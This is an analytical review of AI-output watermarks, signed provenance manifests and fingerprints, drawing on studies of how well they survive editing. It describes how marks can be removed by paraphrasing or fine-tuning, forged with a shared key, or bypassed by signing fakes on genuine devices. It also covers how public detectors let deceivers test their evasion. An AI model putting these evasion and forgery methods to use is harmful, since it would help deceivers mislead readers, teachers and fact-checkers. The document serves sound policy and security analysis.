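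In the earlier university example, AI wrote 40% of the essays, and 60% of those carried a watermark when they left the chatbot. With OpenAI's detection rates and a false-positive rate of 1%, an essay with no detected mark has a 23% chance of being AI-written if students hand in the text untouched, 29% if they change a tenth of the words and 38% if they change a quarter. The same edits weaken the signal equally whether students make them to improve the draft or to avoid detection.

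### The 2023 impossibility argument

Watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal than against careless handling. In the 2023 paper *Watermarks in the Sand*, Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued that no watermark can be "strong", meaning impossible to erase without making the content noticeably worse.

The argument rests on two assumptions. First, the attacker can tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original. Second, the attacker can make small changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and enough of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other. After many changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the request. The detector can flag only a small share of those answers, or it would accuse people who wrote a good answer unaided. If it flags one in a thousand, the altered text has about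 a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged. The attacker needs neither the key nor access to the detector.

The second assumption is the more questionable. Small changes can turn one readable essay into another, but they may not turn one working computer program into a different one, because most of the steps in between would break it. The proof also shows only that removal is possible, which doesn't mean that it is easy or that many people will attempt it. A watermark that only a determined attacker could remove is consistent with the proof and could still be useful for counting AI text in bulk. The researchers argued, however, that an attacker could meet both assumptions with tools weaker than the model that wrote the text. If they are right, people with only mediocre models could remove marks from the best models' text.

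Determined users can defeat the marks now in use. Nemecek and colleagues note that the winning system in a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, removed several kinds of image watermark while keeping the pictures' quality high. They also cite a proof that a broad class of invisible image watermarks is removable. Young and colleagues describe all text watermarks as vulnerable to paraphrasing. Kazempourradi and colleagues evaded every fingerprint based on a neural network with changes too faint to notice.

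It is less clear how many people will try to remove marks. According to the Post, services that erase Sora's visible logo appeared online soon after Sora's release, and EBU Spotlight mentions tools whose makers claim they can remove SynthID. Visible logos also annoy honest users, so demand for removing them doesn't show how many people are trying to deceive.

Someone who removes an AI watermark doesn't need to put anything in its place, because most pictures and paragraphs have never carried one. By contrast, forgers who erased failed banks' names from old banknotes had to add a sound bank's name, because no merchant would have accepted a note without one.

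### Why a shared key allows forgery

Forgers can add false marks as well as remove true ones. A false authenticity mark helps a fake pass as genuine, while a false AI mark can discredit a real photograph or get an honest student accused.

The text watermarks described so far use the same secret key for writing and checking, so anyone who holds it can choose words that score well. Suppose a person with the key writes a 400-token essay by hand. At 100 points, two words would work equally well, and the writer always picks the one the key favours. About half of the other 300 tokens will be favoured by chance, so the essay has 250 favoured tokens instead of the 200 expected by chance. In the one-round watermark, this gives z = 5, as strong a result as for a passage the model wrote itself.

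If a company shares its text watermark key with schools or competitors so they can check for the mark, they can also use the key to forge it. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the signer keeps a private key and gives checkers a different, public one. Banknotes avoid it too, since knowing how to check a security thread doesn't give a cashier the means to make one. This risk of forgery is one reason to have checkers send their queries to the company's own detector, as some of the EU code's options for interoperable detection allow.

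Keeping the key secret doesn't rule out forgery. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) argue that current text watermarks give limited protection against false attribution. They propose a design with two further guarantees. Nobody should be able to craft a text that triggers the detector unless it is close to something the model wrote, and the detector should identify the source whenever it finds a watermark.

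A forger can fake a fingerprint match by altering an unrelated picture until it matches a registered one and is linked to that picture's record. Kazempourradi and colleagues did this with 87% of the pictures they tried against one neural-network method and 60% against another, using very faint changes. Against PDQ, Meta's older method, they succeeded with only 6%, even with much stronger changes. The methods that were best at recognising altered copies were also the easiest to fool, because recognition and forgery both depend on the fingerprint changing smoothly as the picture changes.

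### What a valid signature proves

Content Credentials use sound cryptography, but the standard guarantees less than its icon may suggest. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found only two security claims in the specification. Checking software should detect any tampering with the credentials, and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a part that the signature deliberately leaves unprotected. The specification doesn't guarantee that the picture is truthful, that its date is right, or that two programs will give the same result when checking it.

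The team, which included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, concluded that the standard did not meet even its two claims. In one test, a Google Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in the exclusion range. The researchers changed the location, and a checking program displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace a file's trusted time-stamp undetected, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

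A forger can also use a genuine device to sign a fake image. In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's signing certificate. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked the image, Adobe's program still reported the signature as valid, while another program, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither program reported the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy, since the permitted method involves an online query.

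The signed AI image resembles a $1 note reprinted as a $100, because the part that people test is genuine. Revoking a certificate, like demonetising a series of notes, works only if the people who accept the item hear about it. British shops knew when the round pound would stop being legal tender. A program that doesn't check for revocation can miss that a certificate has been revoked, much as a merchant in 1853 could miss a newly reported counterfeit by using last year's counterfeit detector.

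Revoking the certificate also hurts honest users, because a program that rejected everything signed with it would reject genuine photographs too. A reliable time-stamp could separate the pictures signed before the weakness became known from those signed afterwards, but the researchers managed to replace the time-stamp.

Genuine credentials can also expire. Arizona's Secretary of State took part in a trial of Content Credentials, and an image from it passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They call the idea promising, and say that the Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the specification adopted some of their suggestions. The April version addressed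 none of the rest.

### When the two marks disagree

Nemecek and colleagues, whose test pictures combined an AI watermark with a manifest that didn't mention AI, sort the possible results of checking both layers into a grid:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark found? | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing, from the marks alone |
| No | Yes | A marking tool made or altered the picture, but there is no record of its history |
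| Yes | No | The record is the only evidence, and it is as trustworthy as the signer |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | The two contradict each other, and someone should investigate |

The last row is the valuable one because software that reads only one layer can't produce that result. A deceiver can avoid it by removing the watermark, which moves the picture to the third row. If the generator never added a watermark, the deceiver's picture is already in that row. The comparison can therefore catch only pictures from producers that add watermarks, and mainly when the deceiver didn't know about the watermark.

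Two genuine marks can also interfere with each other by accident. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that adding a watermark changed a standard fingerprint, the ISCC Image-Code, so much that 62% of pictures no longer matched their unmarked originals. A registry should therefore store the fingerprint of the version the producer publishes.

A cashier can hold a banknote to the light and compare the face in its watermark with the printed portrait, but comparing a picture's two layers takes software.

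### Who should have the detector

A public detector helps a journalist check a photograph, but it also lets a deceiver test whether an altered picture will pass. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) calls this the "detection dilemma", in which a detection technology becomes easier to circumvent as more people gain access to it.

Someone trying to evade a mark without access to its detector has to guess whether they have succeeded. By OpenAI's figures, a student who reworded a tenth of a long ChatGPT essay would still have about a two-in-three chance of being detected. With unlimited access to the detector, the student could test the essay before handing it in.

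The EU code makes free public detectors the default for pictures, sound and video, but lets companies restrict access to detectors for free-form text. Paul Friedl objects on Verfassungsblog that this makes detectors most accessible for the media that determined bad actors gain most from faking. The code also requires companies to forbid their users from tampering with marks, but this is unlikely to stop someone who already intends to commit fraud.

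The code's choice does have a practical case, however. A fake photograph may spread to millions of people who have no contact with a verified expert, while teachers and editors, who most want to check text, could apply for access as institutions.

Google bars bulk queries to its detector, but OpenAI added programmatic access to its image and audio checker in July 2026 so that organisations could build checks into their own systems, according to its update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before they make a watermark detector public. They would also give weaker evidence only to forensic investigators.

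So far the public has benefited only modestly in return for the risk. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven had no dedicated public tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every picture made by the company's own generator.

Central banks deal with this dilemma by giving banknotes different levels of security features. A counterfeiter can buy the same ultraviolet lamp as a shopkeeper and test fakes at home for as long as necessary, so the public features have to be hard to make even for people who know exactly what they are. The covert features can rely on secrecy because counterfeiters can't practise on a central bank's sorting machines. An invisible watermark with a public detector has the weaknesses of both, because it depends on secrecy but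 anyone can test against it.

### What more adoption would change

Stripped metadata would be the easiest failure to fix through wider adoption, but platforms would have to do the adopting. Suppose producers attach a manifest to 80% of AI pictures and platforms preserve one manifest in ten, so that 8% reach viewers with a readable record. Getting every producer to attach manifests would raise that share only to 10%, while getting every platform to preserve them would raise it to 80% even if producers did nothing more.

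Wider adoption of marks helps little if the marks don't survive editing. If students at the university change a quarter of the words, raising the share of AI essays with a watermark from 60% to 95% would lower the chance that an unmarked essay is AI-written only from 38% to 36%. Better watermark designs would help more than additional signatories. Wider adoption might even lead more people to remove marks, since those who now avoid them by choosing another tool would have fewer unmarked tools to choose from.

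Contradictory marks would become easier to catch if more generators added watermarks and platforms compared the two layers. Forged signatures could become more common, because every new signer adds a key that someone might steal or misuse. If each signer has a 1% chance of this happening in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% for a trusted list of 10 signers and 63% for a list of 100. Checkers can limit the damage by removing a compromised signer quickly, but the Nikon case suggests they don't always do so.

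When many companies share a watermark, as is starting to happen with SynthID, journalists can check for it more easily, but a deceiver can also use one test to see whether a picture carries a mark from any of those companies.

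## Open-weight models and the choice of a generator that does not mark

The text watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use depend on software on each company's own servers, which uses a secret key to choose each word. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machine controls that choice, and can use an ordinary random number instead of the key. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) warned in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that if open models kept catching up with closed ones, deceivers could use them to avoid any service that marks its text.

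Publishing the marking software with the model doesn't stop someone who wants unmarked output. Mistral offers its marking tools to customers who run its models themselves, but they have to set the secret values, sign files with their own certificate and store the keys. A customer who skips these steps gets unmarked text, much as a user can remove a currency detector from an open-source image editor.

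Signed manifests are no easier to enforce. A program that signs files on a user's machine needs a signing key there, and the user could copy that key and sign anything. The European Commission's code of practice on marking requires companies to keep their signing keys confidential, but makes an exception where local use makes that impossible.

### Building the mark into the model

The alternative is to change the model so that its probabilities carry the watermark. Ordinary sampling then produces marked text, and the user has no separate marking step to skip.

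The usual method is distillation, training one model to imitate another. The developer starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher that writes with a watermark and a student. In the design that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, a key selects a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, based on the preceding word, and the watermark multiplies the odds of choosing those words by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the key selects only "overcast", its chance rises from 50% to 88%. The student then trains until its probabilities match the teacher's, so it gives "overcast" an 88% chance without using the key. The developer publishes the student but keeps the key, and uses it to check texts with the usual test.

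Student models learn some watermarks badly. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenMarkX* that the student hardly learned the pattern when the favoured words depended on a longer run of preceding text. The detector scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method, OpenMark, trains a small network alongside the student to decide which words to favour, so the pattern adapts to what the student can learn.

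A developer can also edit the weights directly. One early method adds small random preferences to a component that most open models lack, so a user who notices the component can delete it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead alters the model's existing final layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each word. The altered layer favours different lists of words depending on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase tends to keep part of the signal.

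To detect OpenStamp's mark, the developer compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original. The original has to stay secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and find the mark. OpenStamp is therefore no use for models whose original weights are already public.

People often customise open image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, with small add-on files. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) criticises existing marks for these add-ons as only loosely tied to how the model generates the image. One kind of mark is in the decoder, which converts the model's internal representation into pixels. A user who replaced the decoder with an unmarked one would presumably get the same picture without the mark.

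### How long trained-in marks last

Many people alter the open-weight models they download. They compress them to fit smaller computers, fine-tune them (train them further on a particular subject), or merge two models by blending their weights. Each of these changes could damage a mark even if the person making it has never heard of watermarks.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, 2026) and the three teams already mentioned measured the damage on small language models. Before any changes, their detectors found the mark in at least 92% of ordinary text passages.

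| Study | Model | Change after release | False positives allowed | Marked passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Compression to 4 bits per weight | 5% | 98–99% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 5% | 50% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 500 steps of training on web text | 5% | 35% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 2,500 steps of training on web text | 5% | 22% |
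| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Equal merge with the unmarked original | 1% | 28% |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 300 steps of training on mathematics | 1% | 43% |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 1,500 steps of training on mathematics | 1% | 17% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Training on one subject, tested on that subject | 1% | 15–25% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Training on one subject, tested on others | 1% | 28–40% |
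| Bakshi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Training to follow instructions, tested on news text | 1% | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Training to follow instructions, tested on answers to instructions | 1% | 70% |

The Gloaguen rows are for the distilled watermark, and the Xue rows are for OpenMark.

Compression is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so it hardly affects the mark. Further training on ordinary text does more damage. People who write such text don't know the key, so they use the favoured words only as often as chance predicts, and the model learns to do the same. Xue and colleagues supported this explanation by fine-tuning a marked model on marked text, which preserved the mark.

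The results from Scharff and colleagues are especially discouraging for catching deceivers. If someone fine-tunes a model to write fake product reviews, the mark is likely to fade fastest in reviews.

Training on more marked text makes the mark last longer, but the improvement takes a great deal of extra training. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small older model, by comparing a watermark trained on about 9 billion tokens with one trained on about 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, the detector found 63% of the marks from the longer training and 47% from the shorter, with 1% false positives. More than 200 times as much training raised detection by 16 percentage points. On a mathematics dataset the gain was larger, from 48% to 81%.

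Scharff and colleagues tried instead to make the mark survive merging. At each training step, their software temporarily blends the marked model with the unmarked original, checks how well the blend imitates the marked teacher, and adjusts the marked model to improve the match. With one common merging method, detection was on average 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary distillation, and up to 51 points higher. This matters because people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, most of them presumably without intending to remove a mark.

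A deceiver can also rewrite the model's text without modifying the model. When Xue and colleagues had another model paraphrase OpenMark's output, detection fell to 32% after one round and 17% after three, at a 1% false positive rate. OpenStamp did better in its own team's test, with 91% detection on Llama 2 and 79% on Mistral 7B, though the two teams tested paraphrasing differently.

Marks can also spread from one model to another. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that when a student model of the same size learned to imitate a marked teacher, detection fell only from 98% to 92%, though it calls a watermark that fully resists retraining an open problem. *TextSeal* (2026) shows that three text watermarks, including Google's SynthID, left traces in a model trained on marked text. An open-weight developer who trains on a marked chatbot's answers might therefore pass on some of its watermark by accident.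 But *TextSeal*'s test examined the student model's own predictions, so it could help show that a developer had copied a chatbot, but not that a particular essay came from the copy.

### What the marks cost in quality

*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) rates distillation as more likely to reduce quality than other ways of building a mark into a model. One measure of quality is perplexity, which is lower when another model can predict the text more easily. On Llama 3 8B, Xue and colleagues measured a perplexity of 3.6 without a watermark, 4.2 with OpenMark and 4.9 with the best-known distilled watermark.

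Effects on test scores were smaller. OpenMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.43 percentage points on four benchmarks, and Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically detectable loss from OpenStamp on three. The main exception was an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. Its accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked version, a loss that developers who compete on agents' performance would notice. The detector recognised 82% of the agent's final answers. For one image generator, a standard quality score worsened by 4.6%.

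The four teams tested no model larger than about 14 billion parameters. Amazon's open-weight Ergo has about 1.1 trillion, almost 80 times as many, so the marks may have greater drawbacks or not last as long in it.

### From a requirement to a suggestion

The EU came close to asking developers to train marks into their models. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) wrote that signatories who supply models to other companies "will implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". For open-weight models, the draft suggested encoding marks in the weights during training, according to the law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).

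The final code, published in June 2026, only encourages model developers to help companies that build on their models comply. The code defines "encouraged" as a voluntary recommendation and uses "will" for what signatories must do. Its requirements apply to companies that provide generative AI systems, such as chatbots. A developer that only publishes a model can sign up voluntarily, and the duty to mark falls on whoever builds a service with it.

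In *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (2026), Bruna Santos and Jacobo Castellanos of WITNESS, the human rights organisation that helped to audit the companies' detectors, call the reliance on voluntary cooperation a significant gap. They argue that nobody can enforce the rules once a model's weights are public and people have fine-tuned it or stripped its marks.

They are right about the gap, but the stricter rule they prefer would also have been limited because it is hard to enforce. Given the test results, a developer couldn't honestly promise that a mark would survive fine-tuning. It could have promised to mark the version it released, which would have covered everyone who ran the model as published or only compressed it, a modest benefit that the final code gave up.

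### How good the open models are

The best open-weight language models are a few months behind the best closed ones on the usual measures of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated the gap for 3 December 2026 from an index of test scores. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

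The gap has persisted since at least 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Scores on public tests may make open models look closer than they are.

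These comparisons concern only language models, so they don't show how close open generators of pictures, video and voices are to closed ones. A deceiver may not need the best generator. If a chatbot released three months ago could write a convincing reference letter, an open-weight model that matches it can too.

### The displacement argument

Many people doubt that AI marks are worthwhile because a deceiver can simply choose another generator. The argument has three premises:

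1. A good generator that doesn't mark its output is available.
2. People who want to deceive know about it and can use it.
3. Those people cause most of the harm.

If all three are true, marking achieves little, because the marks end up on output that was never going to hurt anyone.

People who want good unmarked text don't need an open-weight model. ChatGPT watermarks text only in the EU, and OpenAI and Mistral leave text from their APIs unmarked unless the customer asks for a mark. Even if every company changed these defaults, the open-weight models that people have already downloaded would be as useful for fraud next year as they are today, because nobody can recall them.

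It is less certain that deceivers know about generators that do not mark their output and can use them. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, but researchers and businesses must account for many of those downloads. Demand for services that erase Sora's visible logo suggests that some people prefer removing a mark to changing tools. Similarly, there is no evidence that counterfeiters chose printers without tracking dots.

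Sorting known fakes by the tool that made them would be a biased test of the argument, because marked fakes are easier to trace. Suppose 100 fake pictures are in circulation, 40 from a generator that marks its output and 60 from open-weight models that don't. If the mark survives on half of the 40, investigators can use it to trace 20 pictures. The marking generator would then look like the only source of fakes, although it made fewer than half. A fair test would need fakes traced in some other way, such as through a confession, a seized computer or a company's records of its own users, though company records would miss anyone who ran a model at home.

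The share of deception that marking exposes depends on whether one counts items or harm. Suppose casual users make 900 of 1,000 deceptive items, each doing one unit of harm, and professionals make the other 100, each doing 30 units. If the professionals all use tools that don't mark their output and detectors find 80% of the casual items, marking exposes 72% of the items but only about 18% of the harm. If a professional's item did only twice as much harm as a casual one, marking would expose about 65% of the harm.

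In some of the worst cases, the choice of generator hardly matters. Santos and Castellanos point out that disclosure does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, who are hurt even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. They also criticise the EU's labelling rules for exempting personal, non-professional use, which covers many of the privately made deepfakes that spread widely. They also cite the White House, which has posted synthetic images without labels, and an official account with a large audience doesn't need an obscure generator to mislead people.

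The displacement argument is therefore strong against marks as a defence against professional fraud in text, where good alternatives are easy to find. It is weaker for casual deception and for other uses of marks, such as estimating how many students use AI or checking a claim that a particular chatbot wrote something.

### Defaults, friction and hosting

One reply is that most people accept the default settings. A student who opens a chatbot to write an essay may not think about marks at all, and someone who posts an AI picture as a joke has no reason to look for a generator that doesn't mark its output. If the picture later spreads as news, a fact-checker may still find the mark. Trained-in watermarks could extend this benefit to open-weight models, since a person who runs a compressed copy at home would produce marked text without doing anything extra.

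This reply depends on the defaults, and ChatGPT does not mark text by default outside the EU. Defaults also do little to stop someone who plans a deception in advance, since that person has a reason to look for a generator that does not mark.

The difficulty of running a model also deters some people. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up about 550 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte each, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. But an 8-billion-parameter model compressed the same way takes up about 4 gigabytes, and many laptops can run it. Its writing would be worse than Ergo's, though probably good enough for fake reviews.

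Removing a trained-in mark takes more skill than downloading a model, but only one person has to do it. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that 2,500 steps of further training use about 60 million tokens, a small amount by the standards of AI training. Someone who removed the mark this way could upload the result, and everyone else could then download an unmarked model.

The most practical reply is that hosts can add the watermark. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a website or API that someone else runs. Like the maker of a closed model, the host controls how each word is selected, so it can watermark the text. Mistral already does this for other companies' models in Vibe. The EU code also allows a company to rely on marks from an outside supplier, so a small host doesn't have to develop its own.

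This restores much of the coverage lost when the weights were published, but only for hosts that agree to mark or that European regulators can reach. Someone who wants to deceive can look for a host elsewhere, or rent a server and run the model themselves. Hosts also face stronger commercial pressure not to mark than makers of different chatbots do, because a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model.

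Detection also becomes harder, because a checker may have to consult a separate detector for each host of the same model, unless the hosts share a key and accept the risk of forgery.

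## How readers, platforms and laws treat unmarked content

Readers can't see whether a picture carries an invisible watermark or a signed manifest. They see a label only if a platform has read the mark and decided to show it. Several experiments suggest that people trust an unlabeled post slightly more when the posts around it have warnings or AI labels.

### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began tagging some false news stories as disputed by fact-checkers. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied how this affected stories without a tag. They showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines.

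The tag lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true headlines. These increases were about a third as large as that drop. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

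A second experiment, with 1,568 people, put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked participants whether they would share each story. Participants said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines when none were stamped. When some were stamped, they said they would share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

The stamps still did more good than harm because they covered most of the false headlines. If people had reacted the same way at any level of coverage, stamping less than about 32% of false headlines would have increased their overall sharing. In practice, people should infer less from a missing stamp when stamps are rare.

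David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that inferring truth from a missing tag "is actually perfectly rational". This was true in the second experiment, where participants knew that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 (80%) were true, compared with 50% of the whole set. But if fact-checkers reach only 1% of the false stories on a social media site where half the stories are false, a missing tag raises the chance that a story is true from 50% to about 50.3%, which should be too small a change to notice.

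Some participants saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines as well. The unstamped headlines were then half true and half false, so a missing stamp gave no clue to whether a headline was true. The implied truth effect disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share an unstamped headline than when no headlines had stamps. This suggests that AI labels would mislead people less if many genuine pictures carried an authenticity mark too.

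### Do AI labels have the same effect?

Unlike a fact-check, an AI label shows how an item was made, not whether its claim is true. Three studies have tested whether labeling some items also changes how people see the unlabeled ones.

| Study | Participants | Labels shown | Effect on labelled items | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 people in two experiments | On some of the AI pictures in political news posts | Pictures seemed less authentic, and people believed the posts less even when the claims were true | Seemed more authentic |
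| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 German Instagram users | On three of six AI pictures | Perceived authenticity fell by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Perceived authenticity rose by 0.02 |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | On all twelve AI pictures, or with some deliberate mistakes | People rejected more false claims but also more true ones | People believed more false claims illustrated with human-made pictures |

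*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* is the largest of the three. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, mixed six AI pictures with six news photographs of real events and asked participants whether each event had happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost exactly the same amount. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose about a fifth as much as belief in labelled ones fell. The rise was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). Greater trust in real photographs is not a bad thing, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that labels help deceivers. The researchers say their sample was too small to settle this.

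Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found that labels left people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. Participants judged the claims in 24 social media posts, which combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated pictures. They rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But labels also made them more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs.

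Participants in the experiment treated a missing AI label as a sign that the claim was true. That inference would be unsound even if every AI company marked everything, because a real photograph of one event can illustrate a false story about another. In one group, a third of the labels were deliberately wrong, but participants still relied on them and believed more false claims with AI pictures than people who saw accurate labels. A deceiver who gets an AI picture past the labelling system may therefore benefit from the labels on other AI pictures.

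Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover. All of these experiments were surveys, mostly of paid volunteers, and the effects on unlabelled items were small. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a more representative sample of British adults, but it compared one text with and without an AI label and did not test how labels affect other posts.

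### Too trusting of silence

Economists' argument that silence reveals bad news depends on people being suspicious of whoever stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game where one player could reveal or withhold private information and the other had to respond. The theory predicts that nearly everyone will disclose, but players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the responding players were not suspicious enough of silence, as the players who withheld information had accurately predicted.

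Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and buyers who see no rating guess 2.5. Sellers whose products rate 1 or 2 gain by not disclosing the rating, and all other sellers disclose. The undisclosed products therefore average about 1.5, a full point below the buyers' guess. If buyers learned this, they would lower their guess, and sellers with a 2 would start disclosing too.

Jin and colleagues found the excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback. A shopkeeper who accepts a fake note finds out when the bank refuses it, but a person who believes a fake picture on social media may never find out. There is therefore little reason to expect viewers to learn from experience to distrust unsigned pictures.

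Some readers are more suspicious, though. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Those who thought a picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet worse by a similar amount, even when the photograph was genuine. Part of this gap may arise because readers who already distrust an outlet suspect its pictures. Still, an honest newspaper can lose readers over an authentic photograph, which gives it a reason to want an authenticity mark that readers understand.

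### What producers and platforms make of an unmarked item

Anthropic warns its users that finding no mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* cautions that if institutions come to see a watermark check as the authoritative test of AI use, people who know how to avoid the watermark will escape suspicion more easily than they do now. A student who hands in an entirely AI-written essay after swapping some synonyms could cite the clean result in their defence.

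Social media sites usually tell viewers nothing about unlabeled content. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, most large platforms rely on users to disclose realistic AI content, and several also look for Content Credentials. A missing label therefore means only that the uploader didn't disclose AI use and that the site found no mark it could read.

A missing label is stronger evidence that a picture is real on some platforms than on others. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn labelled 67% of the AI items and Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105). If half of the pictures in each platform's feed were AI-made and the platforms caught them at those rates, an unlabelled picture would have a 25% chance of being AI-made on LinkedIn and a 46% chance on Instagram.

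YouTube has also started to mark some genuine material, displaying "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the Content Credentials support it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend marking more genuine material, because people in their study were already more inclined to doubt claims than to believe them. This could reproduce the benefit of the "TRUE" stamps, but those stamps covered three-quarters of the true headlines, a far larger share than cameras that sign their output are likely to cover of genuine material soon.

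### China's three categories

China's rules give platforms the most detailed instructions for unmarked items. They took effect on 1 September 2025, and Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and the social media sites Douyin and Xiaohongshu were among those complying. AI content needs both a visible label and a hidden one, normally a record in the file's metadata. A platform that receives an upload then sorts it by the evidence available:

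| Evidence the platform has | Label it must add |
|---|---|
| The file's metadata records that AI made it | Confirmed AI-generated |
| There is no such metadata, but the uploader declares that AI made it | Possibly AI-generated |
| There is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other signs of AI | Suspected AI-generated |
| None of these | No label |

A platform needs some positive sign of AI to treat an item as "suspected", so an ordinary unmarked photograph should stay unlabelled. However, the rules prohibit tampering with labels.

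Accounts differ on whether Chinese platforms must detect AI-generated content. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes a duty to detect and label all three categories. But Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that an official at the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said detection was not mandatory and presented this as a way to keep platforms' costs manageable. If platforms have that choice, a missing label on a site with a good detector will be stronger evidence that content is not AI-generated than a missing label on a site that only reads metadata.

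Platforms must also write their conclusion into the file's metadata, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains. A platform's guess can therefore become a mark that travels with the file. Suppose a site receives 1,000 posts with no metadata or declaration, and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 70% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones would mark 88 posts as suspected AI content, including 18 written by people.

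A wrong label can reduce a post's audience. China Daily (2025) described a post labelled "Suspected AI-Generated Content" that the platform's recommendation system then showed to far fewer people. A spokesperson said that undisclosed AI content could lead to a lower ranking, a collapsed post or a suspended account. The platform was applying its own policy, since this happened in March 2025, before the national rules took effect.

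### Duties on platforms in California and India

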